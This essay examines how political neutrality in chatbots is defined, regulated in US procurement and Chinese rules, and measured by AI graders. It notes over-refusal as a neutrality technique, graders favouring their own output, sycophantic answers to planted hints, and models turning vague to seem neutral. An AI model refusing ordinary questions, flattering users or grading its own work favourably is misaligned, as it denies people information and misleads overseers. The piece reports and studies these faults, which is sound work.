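| Technique | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't discuss that question." |
| Avoidance | "Australia made voting in federal elections compulsory in 1924." |
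| Reasonable pluralism | "Supporters say that governments then have to care about everyone, including poorer people, who tend to vote less. Opponents say that people have a right to stay at home." |
| Output transparency | "Yes, because turnout would be more equal. This answer takes one side, and many people would disagree with it." |

Refusal is easy to understand and keeps the chatbot out of the argument, but the user learns nothing. It can also harm people, such as members of a minority who ask about their legal rights and get no answer. A chatbot that refuses questions about one party more often than questions about another is biased, even though each refusal looks neutral.

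In avoidance, the chatbot gives the user a related fact instead of answering. The user gets some information but may be confused about why the chatbot changed the subject, and the choice of fact can suggest an opinion. Fisher and colleagues give the example of someone who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. If the chatbot replies that the current share is 30%, the user may take that as approval of 30%. The fact about Australia has the same problem because it presents compulsory voting as normal.

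Reasonable pluralism means presenting all the reasonable views. This gives the user the most information, but the answers can be long and tiring to read. It is also hard to decide which views are reasonable, a term that Rawls deliberately left vague. The answer in the table leaves out the views that elections are pointless and that only taxpayers should vote.

With output transparency, a chatbot may take a side if it labels the answer as one-sided. The user can then discount the answer, but perhaps not enough. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence people's political decisions even when people know about the bias.

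Three more techniques concern how one system behaves across all its answers. Under uniform neutrality, a chatbot answers everyone in the same way and treats similar subjects alike. It would tell people in liberal and conservative states equally clearly where to register to vote, and if asked how it felt about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, it would express similar feelings about both. It could not tailor its answers, which is a drawback for someone who wants help choosing a candidate. It could also take a side while treating all users the same, for example by telling every user that voting should be compulsory.

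Under reflective neutrality, which is nearly the opposite of uniform neutrality, the chatbot mirrors the user's views, much as a therapist might repeat a patient's thought without judging it. It would tell a libertarian that compulsory voting is an abuse of state power and tell a socialist that it gives the poor a voice. Each user gets an answer that suits them but no good reason to reconsider. A developer cannot apply both techniques to the same question, so no chatbot could use all eight techniques at once.

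Under system transparency, the developer publishes what it knows about a model's leanings and where they come from. Fisher and colleagues propose doing this with a label like the one on packaged food. The chatbot could go on supporting compulsory voting, and users could look up how often it takes that side on similar questions. The leaning would remain and would still influence anyone who never read the label.

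The last technique, neutrality through diversity, applies to the AI systems in use as a group. One company's chatbot might support compulsory voting and another's might oppose it, and people could compare them as they compare newspapers. This works only if people know how the systems lean, use more than one, and can choose among systems that lean in different directions. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most models had a liberal bias.

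They rate the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's freedom to get the information they want. None of the eight does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest and falls short only on the user's freedom. That rating seems generous, because a system that gives everyone the same slanted answer would count as fair.

A developer must also decide which questions call for which technique. Fisher and colleagues made these decisions themselves when they tested several models in early 2025, and they called their choices subjective. They wanted several viewpoints on political opinions, but direct answers on 48 statements that they wrote from the articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered about 65% of the questions about rights directly. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 69% of them, which the researchers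 counted as undesired behaviour. Both models are now old, but the choice of norm still matters. The Declaration includes a right to paid holidays, which is a common subject of political dispute in the United States. An auditor who treated that right as disputed would have preferred Claude's behaviour.

### Equal space for unequal evidence

Presenting two sides can mislead people when the evidence strongly favours one of them. Critics of journalism call this "both-sidesism", and Fisher and colleagues list it among the costs of reasonable pluralism. Suppose that 95 of 100 relevant studies support one answer to a factual question, while the public is split 60 to 40. A chatbot could divide its space equally, 60 to 40, or 95 to 5. If it aims to tell people what the evidence shows, only the last comes close, and even that is crude because one careful study can be stronger evidence than ten poor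 ones.

If the chatbot's aim is to describe a public debate, the 60 to 40 split may be right. The shares of studies and of voters are facts, but neither determines which aim the chatbot should have.

Many political questions also mix facts with values. Someone who asks whether a country should close its nuclear power stations needs to know how many people die from accidents, air pollution and climate change. They also have to weigh a small risk of a disaster against a steady number of deaths from other fuels. A chatbot can state the evidence on deaths and then describe how different people weigh the risks. This is probably the best general approach, because it avoids inventing a factual controversy or implying that the facts settle the question.

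Somebody still has to decide when a factual question is settled, and Rudner's argument applies to that decision. A developer who drops a minority view too early will mislead millions of people if the view turns out to be right, while one who keeps it too long will make an error seem credible. Fisher and colleagues cite whether human activity causes climate change as a question that fixed rules handle badly, because people interpret the rules differently. A developer could treat it as a question of fact, as the evidence supports, but someone else could classify it as political opinion and ask for balance.

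Truthful answers can also look biased. Suppose users ask a chatbot to check ten false claims, seven from politicians in one party and three from politicians in another, and it corrects all ten. It has then contradicted one party more than twice as often as the other. An auditor who expected it to correct both parties equally often would report a bias, while an auditor who checked only for accuracy would find nothing wrong. The chatbot applied the same standard to everyone, so it was neutral in justification but not in effect.

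### Neutrality as a condition of government contracts

The US government now requires the language models it buys to be accurate and neutral. This requirement began with *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Its "ideological neutrality" principle requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

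The order applies only to federal purchases, and it states that the government should be hesitant to regulate what AI models do in the private market. Caution also makes legal sense because, as Fisher and colleagues note, the First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as individuals'. The government has more freedom to specify what it wants when it is a customer.

Supporters argue that the government should not buy products that put an ideology ahead of the truth. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," Trump said, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order cites one model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures, and another that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images for other races. These are reasonable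 complaints. In Phillips-Brown's terms, the first model's developer let another value override the aim of historical accuracy, and the second model failed any test of uniform treatment.

Critics object to the definition. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asks what being free of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" means in practice. The order counts as DEI both suppressing facts about race and sex and using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. But how much unconscious bias affects hiring is partly a factual question. If a model cites research that finds an effect, one official could call the answer truthful and another could call it dogma. DEI is also the only dogma the order names. Singling out one side's ideas makes the rule hard to defend as neutral in its justification, even if a fair-minded official could apply it evenly.

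The order bans only intentional partisan judgments, and it exempts those the user can see. It would not obviously cover an unintended lean like the one Fulay and colleagues found. The order also lets vendors comply by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. This is close to what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency.

#### What vendors have to show

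The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order in December 2025. The guidance, which its director issued as Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats the two principles but leaves out the reference to DEI. Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary document about the model, the system or its data
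- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask about system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. Vought's example of such a test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, a method that AI companies also use on their own models. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying procedures. The guidance expires two years after it was issued unless the budget office extends it.

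The guidance sets no minimum score for a model and doesn't say how large a difference between two answers counts as bias. *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, therefore treats the guidance as a set of disclosure duties. But officials still have to decide what counts as a violation, because a vendor that refuses to correct one can lose its contract and, under the order, must then pay for removing the model.

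Agencies have since filled this gap in different ways. Under the contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. This goes further than the ban on intentional partisanship, because a model can systematically favour a party by accident. The vendor must test for bias, check every year that the system still complies, and fix, at its own expense, any serious bias the government identifies. If it doesn't, the department can withhold payment.

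The clause is impossible to satisfy if read literally, because it also requires factual and accurate answers, and a factual answer about whether vaccines cause autism disadvantages the viewpoint that they do. The department presumably doesn't want its chatbots to be neutral on that question, so someone has to decide which viewpoints the clause protects.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has changed its wording more than once. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), again named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma. A June revision removed the reference but still required a neutral, nonpartisan tool, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The revision also listed some ways a vendor might introduce partisan judgments, including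 the choice of training data.

Both drafts let the government test models with benchmarks it does not have to disclose, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes of the later one. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a vendor to train a model just to pass. But a vendor that failed might not know what the government had counted as bias, and outsiders could not check whether the questions treated both parties alike.

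Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the neutrality principles and other terms, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. GSA still issued a clause around the start of October, before formal rulemaking. The clause incorporated some of the public comments, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that it took effect on 19 October.

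The Pentagon has had similar trouble with definitions. In January 2026 its leadership ordered officials to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a main criterion for buying AI. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a critic who called that deadline "unrealistic for such a fundamentally difficult challenge", and the legal commentary *Governance as a "Blocker"* objects that the criterion is undefined. On 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers templates for contracts and for requesting vendors' documents. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance with the White House principles is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the language to the risks of a particular purchase.

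These rules could change quickly, since a future president can revoke an executive order. A bill to write the order into law reached the House of Representatives in August 2025. The American Institute of Physics lists five Republican co-sponsors and no Democratic ones in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government Act of 2025* (2025).

#### China's stated values

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The government does not ask chatbots to be politically neutral. A chatbot that avoided criticism of the Communist Party could be neutral relative to the aim in the regulations, which already includes the party's values, but it would not be neutral relative to the aim of informing people about politics.

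Stating the values openly helps companies understand which side the government wants them to take, but not where every limit lies. It doesn't help users who reject those values. The American rules leave more room for disagreement because they cover only what the government buys and allow partisan answers when a user requests them. But an American official deciding whether an answer about systemic racism is fact or dogma also needs a political standard, which the word "neutral" does not provide.

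A company that sells in both countries may have to tell one government whether it changed a model to comply with the other's regulations. Vought's guidance lets agencies ask vendors about changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and GSA's June draft would require vendors to disclose them.

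## What happens when one AI system grades another for bias

American agencies can ask AI vendors for the results of bias tests. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each published a political bias test in late 2025, and both used a language model to grade the answers. To build such an AI grader, a company writes questions, defines bias in a set of instructions called a rubric, and may prepare reference answers that meet its standard. It then picks a model to apply the rubric, turns that model's judgments into a score, and checks some of the judgments against those of people or other models. OpenAI and Anthropic made different choices at almost every step.

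### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, which the company took from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural disputes. Each topic has five questions, ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The angry conservative one complains of an invasion and asks why the military isn't stopping it.

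OpenAI's models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on angry ones. Angry liberal questions had the strongest effect. A company that left out the angry questions would therefore get a better score for the same model.

The rubric covers five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
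- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

Fisher and colleagues listed eight ways to approximate neutrality, including refusing, openly taking a side, and mirroring the user. A model could lose points for any of these three under OpenAI's rubric. OpenAI's norm is closest to what Fisher and colleagues call reasonable pluralism.

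OpenAI also prepared a reference answer to each question to illustrate the standard of objectivity in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It used these answers both to write the rubric and to check the grader's scores. That check can reveal whether the grader misapplies the company's standard, but not whether the standard itself is flawed. Suppose the reference answers on immigration consistently gave more space to humanitarian concerns than to security. Under a rubric based on them, that imbalance would count as normal, and a grader that rated them as objective would look accurate.

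The grader was GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. It scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%, but those models included GPT-5 thinking, so it was also grading its own answers. The improvement may well be real, but scores from another company's grader would have been more convincing.

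Even the reference answers, OpenAI's own examples of objectivity, did not score zero, which the company attributes to a strict rubric. A score of 0.1 should therefore be compared with the reference answers' scores rather than with zero.

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. "All responses" includes non-political ones, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

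### Anthropic's matched pairs

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether a model gives both political sides equal help. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for a case for the Democrats' healthcare policies, and the other for the Republicans'. The requests were for essays, stories, jokes or analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read both answers and judged whether they were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

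| Model | Developer | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% | Yes |

These results are from November 2025, and the models tested now have successors. Anthropic treated the top four as about equally even-handed. The last column matters because Claude's system prompt includes instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic found that such prompts can make an appreciable difference.

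Helping both sides equally is a demanding standard when the evidence favors one side, because a grader that compares strength of evidence could mark a model down for being accurate. Anthropic also weighted every pair of prompts equally. It acknowledged that an ideal test might give more weight to topics the public cares about, which would change the scores even if the models stayed the same.

A model that refused every request would be perfectly consistent, so Anthropic counted refusals separately. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also counted how often answers acknowledged the other side, which Claude Opus 4.1 did most, in 46% of responses. Anthropic regards this as a good sign, though someone who asked for a persuasive essay might find the caveats annoying.

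### Why two graders disagreed about Llama 4

Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts to check Claude's grading. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, and staff read the answers to find out why. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude failed. In some of these pairs, one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. In others, both answers were helpful but one was much better argued.

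The rubric gives some support to both graders. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) reused it and printed the version given to its own graders. Under that version, the content of the two answers may differ as long as the model doesn't help one side and decline to help the other. The grader is also supposed to consider evidence and persuasiveness, but the three possible verdicts cover only whether the model helped or declined. A strong essay paired with a weak one will therefore pass if the grader goes by the verdicts and fail if it goes by the quality criteria.

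The disagreement is about what even-handedness requires, so a more capable grader would not settle it. Anthropic could have settled it by rewriting the rubric, and Llama 4's score would then have depended on which interpretation Anthropic chose.

Part of the gap may also have a technical cause. Claude's grades came from the probability it assigned to each verdict. Those probabilities weren't available for GPT-5, so Anthropic couldn't apply the same confidence threshold to both graders.

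### What agreement between graders shows

Claude Sonnet 4.5's even-handedness verdicts matched GPT-5's 92% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1's 94% of the time. In a similar evaluation, human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time. Anthropic concluded that models were much more consistent than people.

Consistency is useful because a company comparing two versions of a chatbot doesn't want the result to depend on who graded them. But consistency doesn't show that the verdicts are right. Two models that learned from similar text could agree because they share a mistake. An AI grader may also hide differences of opinion, as majority votes do with hate-speech labels.

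High agreement is also easy to reach when most pairs pass. The six scores in Anthropic's table average about 90%. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would still agree on

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$$

of them. The 92% is clearly better than that, but by less than it first appears. To find out whether Claude's verdicts match people's, one would have to compare the two directly on the same pairs, and preferably on many of the pairs that somebody thinks should fail.

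### Newer models, other languages

Amayuelas and colleagues applied the rubric to 11 models in use in early 2026, most of them smaller and cheaper than the ones in Anthropic's table. They tested 14 topics in 16 languages, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the grader. Gemini 3 Flash itself scored highest, at 99.6%. Mistral Large scored 98.8%, Grok 4 Fast 89.9%, GPT-5.4 mini 83.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 81.2%, while Cohere's Aya Expanse scored lowest, at 69.2%. These figures can't show whether the companies improved after 2025, because the requests and languages were different too.

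A grader that ranks itself first looks suspicious, so it helps that the team also used graders from OpenAI and Cohere. On the same pairs, those two graders rated Gemini 3 Flash's answers slightly higher than Gemini 3 Flash did.

The overall rate of even-handedness, however, depended heavily on the grader. On 2,419 pairs that all three had graded, Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% even-handed and GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2% even-handed. If a government buyer required 90%, the choice of grader alone would decide whether this set of answers passed. The researchers read 12 of the disputed cases and agreed with Gemini 3 Flash in 11. GPT-5.4 mini had counted a response as help if it contained substantial text, even when the text argued against what the user wanted. Anthropic had seen something similar with GPT-5.

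The three graders did agree about where the problems were. Gender, immigration and climate change had the lowest scores, and when an answer was uneven, it usually favoured the side supporting the policy. That side always comes first in the printed prompt, so the order could have contributed. But the models also hedged more when they argued against a policy and refused such requests 2.86 times as often, and neither of those measures depended on comparing two answers.

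*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a different kind of audit, in which an AI grader checked the integrity of research papers written by AI agents. When the team regraded 30 of the papers with another model and set-up, the companies whose agents had written them ranked in the same order, but twice as many papers passed. An AI grader therefore seems better suited to comparing systems than to certifying that one meets a fixed standard, though 30 papers is a small sample.

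The language of the questions also matters. OpenAI tested in American English and reported that, in early results, the main kinds of bias were consistent across regions. Amayuelas and colleagues had each model write passages supporting a policy, opposing it and treating it neutrally, then used text analysis to measure where the neutral passages fell between the other two. The prompting language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. But 88% of the total variation came from differences between prompts in the same language on the same topic, so an auditor needs to test many wordings before concluding anything about one model.

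### Asking the public instead

A different approach is to let users decide what counts as slanted. In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political scientists Hall, Westwood and Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that respondents compared anonymised answers side by side, so a company's reputation could not affect their ratings.

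On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Google's Gemini did comparatively well, with respondents seeing no slant on 21 topics, a left slant on six and a right slant on three, according to Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*. Respondents saw models from Anthropic, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek as left-leaning to different degrees. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the models gave more ambivalent answers, which users found more neutral.

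Hall wrote in *AI's Political Architecture* that, without better tools, technology executives effectively decide the ideological direction of their models. A survey gives outsiders a measure that doesn't depend on a company's rubric, and it can pick up a tone that the rubric doesn't list. It also tests something different from Anthropic's pairs, because a model could write equally good essays for both parties and still lean left when asked a plain question.

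But using public perception as the standard is also a value choice. Suppose most respondents wrongly believe that crime rose last year. A correct answer would seem slanted to many of them, and a model could improve its rating by being vague. The researchers also chose American respondents, and the same answers might look centrist or even conservative in Denmark. They told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that they were assessing how users perceive the models' default slant, not the companies' motives, which is a sensible limit on what the study can show. A company that tried to reduce perceived slant would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

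### Order, family and length

Researchers have measured several faults in AI graders that are unrelated to the norm they apply, including sensitivity to order. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers swapped the positions of two answers. GPT-4o gave the same verdict in both orders in only 77.6% of comparisons, and Claude 3.5 in 83.2%. With three or four answers to compare, both models' consistency fell below 50%. Those models are old, but small models still have the problem. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) tested four small models that checked answers against regulations, and found that rearranging the questions in the checklist could reduce their agreement with reference labels by up to 25 percentage points. An auditor can run every comparison in both orders and discard the verdicts that change, but this doubles the number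 of runs.

Graders may also favour their own output. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, Cohere's Command A rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two graders did. The graders from Google and OpenAI showed no clear preference for their own. Dussert cites a study of job applications in which models favoured applications written by a model from their own family, with a bias of 67% to 82% depending on the model.

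Some apparent favouritism comes from shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined models that graded other models' answers to factual questions. If the grader would have given the same wrong answer, it marked that answer correct. Graders therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company. They underrated stronger models because they marked right answers wrong on questions they got wrong themselves. Hiding which model wrote an answer would not fix this.

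Many AI graders score longer answers higher. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that automatically correcting for length can make grading less accurate. For one set of news summaries, people's quality scores rose strongly with length (a correlation of 0.79), so removing the grader's preference for length made it worse at finding the best summaries. The correction helped on another test, where length was unrelated to quality. An auditor has to know whether people have good reason to prefer longer answers before calling the grader's preference a bias.

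### Why more graders add little

If one AI grader is unreliable, a company could use a panel and take a vote. How much this helps depends on whether the graders make the same mistakes. Suppose $k$ graders are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$. In terms of reducing random error, the panel is worth

$$k_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent graders. With no correlation, 32 graders are worth 32. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 32/16.5, or about 1.9, and even an infinite number would be worth only 2.

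Real panels seem to be close to that. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Many people had already labelled each item, so the researchers could compare the models with the whole spread of human opinion. The panel was worth about two independent votes on a measure that counts only whether each model gave the accepted answer. It was worth 2.3 to 3.8 people for reproducing the split of human opinion. A measure of how varied the errors were gave 4.2 to 6.5, but varied errors don't guarantee that the average is right.

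Li and colleagues estimated that adding more models of the same kind would barely help, since the 32 already achieved at least 94% of what an unlimited panel could. They also tried replacing up to two of the most accurate models in panels of five or seven with models that ranked 15th or lower but made different mistakes. This made the panels more varied and raised their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

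Different types of AI grader can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models from two vendors and found that both kinds tended to be wrong on the same cases. Language models told to avoid a known fault of one decision model still repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Passing cases from one kind of grader to the other brought only small gains.

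### A second model that checks the first

A company could also have a second model read the first model's reasoning and correct it, instead of collecting separate verdicts from a panel. Wang and colleagues tried this in *Chain-of-Models*. Their first model, Qwen2.5-72B, answered multiple-choice questions on maths, chemistry, history and psychology, to which the researchers had added a hint in favour of one option. The hint might claim that most people chose that option (bandwagon), that experts recommended it (authority) or that the user believed it (sycophancy), or it might be an irrelevant remark (distraction). The second model saw the question, the hint, and Qwen's reasoning and answer, then gave the final answer without being told to look for bias.

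| Who answers | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen, then GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen, then GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen, then Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 alone | 87.5% | 82.0% | 97.0% | 88.0% |

Kimi-K2.5 resisted the hints very well when it answered alone, but it was a poor auditor of Qwen. On bandwagon questions, it cut the share of correct answers by more than half. A company that picked its auditor based on how unbiased each model was on its own would probably have picked Kimi and made its system worse. GPT-4o was the best auditor for three kinds of hint but didn't help with sycophancy, where GLM-5 was best.

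The team then wrote a rule for choosing an auditor for each kind of hint:

$$\text{score} = 0.2\,d + 0.3\,r + 0.5\,e$$

Here $d$ is how differently the two models behave, $r$ is how well the candidate resists the hint alone, and $e$ is how well it corrected Qwen on trial questions. On fresh questions, accuracy was 0.884 with the selected auditors, 0.824 with GPT-4o as the only auditor and 0.805 with no auditor. Without $e$, the rule chose Kimi every time and accuracy fell to 0.660.

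The selected auditors beat GPT-4o only because the sycophancy questions went to GLM-5. The difference between GPT-4o and no auditor is about eight questions out of 400, and Wang and colleagues warn that gaps of a few points may be noise. Using their rule also requires knowing in advance which kind of bias is present.

The larger obstacle is that $e$ requires questions with known answers, which tests of political bias lack. The researchers did run a version that used human preferences in place of correct answers and included hints about what the user believed. Accuracy rose from 25.5% for Qwen alone to 53.0% when GPT-4o checked it, but GPT-4o alone scored 58.5%. Replacing Qwen with GPT-4o would have worked better than auditing it, though the company might have had another reason to keep Qwen, such as cost.

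### Sending disagreements to people

When graders disagree, a company usually averages their scores or takes a vote. Dussert proposes treating the disagreement as a warning instead. In her design, several models score each answer against a regulation, and the system accepts the result if their scores are close but refers it to a person if the spread exceeds a threshold. Dussert leaves testing this part empirically to future work.

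Having people review the pairs on which AI graders disagree could be useful in a case like Llama 4. Reviewers there would have seen the pairs on which the rubric was unclear, and they could have decided what it ought to require. The company would still have to decide how much disagreement should trigger a review, weighing reviewers' time against the disputes they would miss.

The main weakness is that the graders may all make the same confident error, in which case their scores are close together and nobody checks them. Dussert's four models matched the labels on her 49 test cases between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, so they made many errors that they could have shared. A company could partly guard against this by also having people review a random sample of the cases on which the graders agree.

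People also need to check the test questions. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built an AI auditor that looks for faults in tests, such as ambiguous instructions or wrong answer keys. It reported major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 test items, and in 42.2% of those on safety and alignment. But on one set of items whose faults experts had catalogued, only half of its findings closely matched a known fault, and 71% matched at least partly. The researchers left out inherently subjective tests because the auditor needs a correct answer, which would exclude most of a test like OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

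### How much human labelling a grader can save

A company can combine a cheap grader with a small number of human judgments. The standard method uses people to estimate the grader's average error, then subtracts that error from its score. Suppose an AI grader passes 90% of 10,000 pairs. People label 200 other pairs and pass 86% of them, while the grader passes 91% of the same 200. It is too generous by five points, so the corrected estimate is

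$$90\% + (86\% - 91\%) = 85\%$$

The result is right on average no matter how biased the grader is. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to cases where researchers choose which models to compare as the feedback comes in.

The remaining question is how many human labels the grader saves. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit for pass-or-fail tests. If $\rho$ is now the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones, the grader can stretch each human label by a factor of at most

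$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

They then showed that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half when the grader is right no more often than the tested model passes. The factor is then at most two, so even with unlimited free AI grades, the company needs at least half as many human labels as it would without a grader.

Suppose 900 of a chatbot's 1,000 pairs are even-handed, and a grader judges 900 of the 1,000 correctly. If it catches 50 of the 100 uneven pairs, it must also have wrongly flagged 50 even-handed ones, so half of its flags are false. The correlation is about 0.44 and the factor is 1.25, so an audit that would otherwise need 1,000 human labels still needs about 800.

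This limit is hard to avoid in political bias tests because chatbots score so high on them. If a chatbot's true even-handedness were 97%, a grader would have to be right about more than 97% of pairs to have any chance of avoiding the limit. Human graders in Anthropic's evaluation agreed with each other on only 85% of pairs.

Dorner and colleagues also showed why a grader with high agreement can rank models wrongly. In the worst case, the errors of a grader that is right 92% of the time could raise one model's score by eight points and lower another's by eight, so only a gap of more than 16 points guarantees the correct order. In Anthropic's table, only Llama 4 is that far from the others, and it is the model on which Claude and GPT-5 differed most. The distortion can be smaller in practice because errors often affect similar models in similar ways. But when the researchers used Llama 3 70B,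 which was right 79% of the time, to grade ten leading models on a general-knowledge test, the ranking changed considerably.

A grader can save labels beyond this limit when the tested model is much weaker, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A company with plenty of labelled examples could also train a specialised grader. In the experiments, savings of more than half were rare and mostly came from using leading models to grade much weaker ones.

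These calculations all treat the human labels as correct. If Democrats and Republicans would give failing grades to different pairs, the correction adjusts the grader's average to match the labels of whichever group the company hired.

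## The regress of auditors

If people's labels correct an AI grader, somebody still has to check the people. A company could hire a second group to review the labels, but that group would have opinions too. The public administration scholar Alan Shark calls this the "infinite regress problem" in Route Fifty's *AI auditing AI*, a 2025 commentary on using AI systems to check each other. As an argument against neutral auditing, it goes like this:

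1. Every audit applies a norm.
2. Every norm is a value choice.
3. Checking that choice requires a further norm, which is also a value choice.
4. So no audit is neutral.

The first premise is true by the definition of a bias audit. The second holds for most norms of fairness and political balance, but it has exceptions. An auditor who expects a digit reader to read a 7 as a 7 has hardly made a value choice. The conclusion follows without the third, because if every norm is a value choice, the first audit already depends on one. The chain of auditors matters only to someone who hopes that another audit will remove that choice.

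The argument also mixes three doubts. Suppose a claimant distrusts DWP's finding of "minimal concerns" about its fraud model. She might doubt its justification and ask why a ratio has to fall outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 to count as notable. She might doubt its reliability and ask whether the statisticians' test would have detected unfair treatment. Or she might not trust the department and suspect that it would have hidden a bad result. She could raise each doubt again with whoever answered it, so there are three regresses. An answer to one may not help with the others, because an honest statistician can use a faulty test and a reliable test can apply a norm that nobody should accept.

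### When an endless chain is harmless

Some endless series are not a problem. Every whole number has a successor, which has its own successor, and hardly anyone objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* contrasts this with a case in which Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on. Anne's sugar has a source if the line ends with someone who had a bag without borrowing it, but not if the line of borrowers never ends.

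An auditor can have its own evidence of credibility, such as a record of finding faults that someone planted to test it. Other people can check that record, and others can check them, but the record counts as evidence even if the checking never ends. If auditors had only the credibility that the next auditor lent them, none would ever have any. It is harmless to say that somebody could check any auditor, but if somebody must check each auditor before anyone trusts it, nobody can ever trust one, because every checker would need to be checked first.

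The philosopher Ricki Bliss, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that an endless chain can explain each of its members by the next one without explaining why there are any members at all. Similarly, every auditor in a chain might have good evidence about the one below even though nobody has shown that this whole way of auditing detects unfairness.

### Why this norm?

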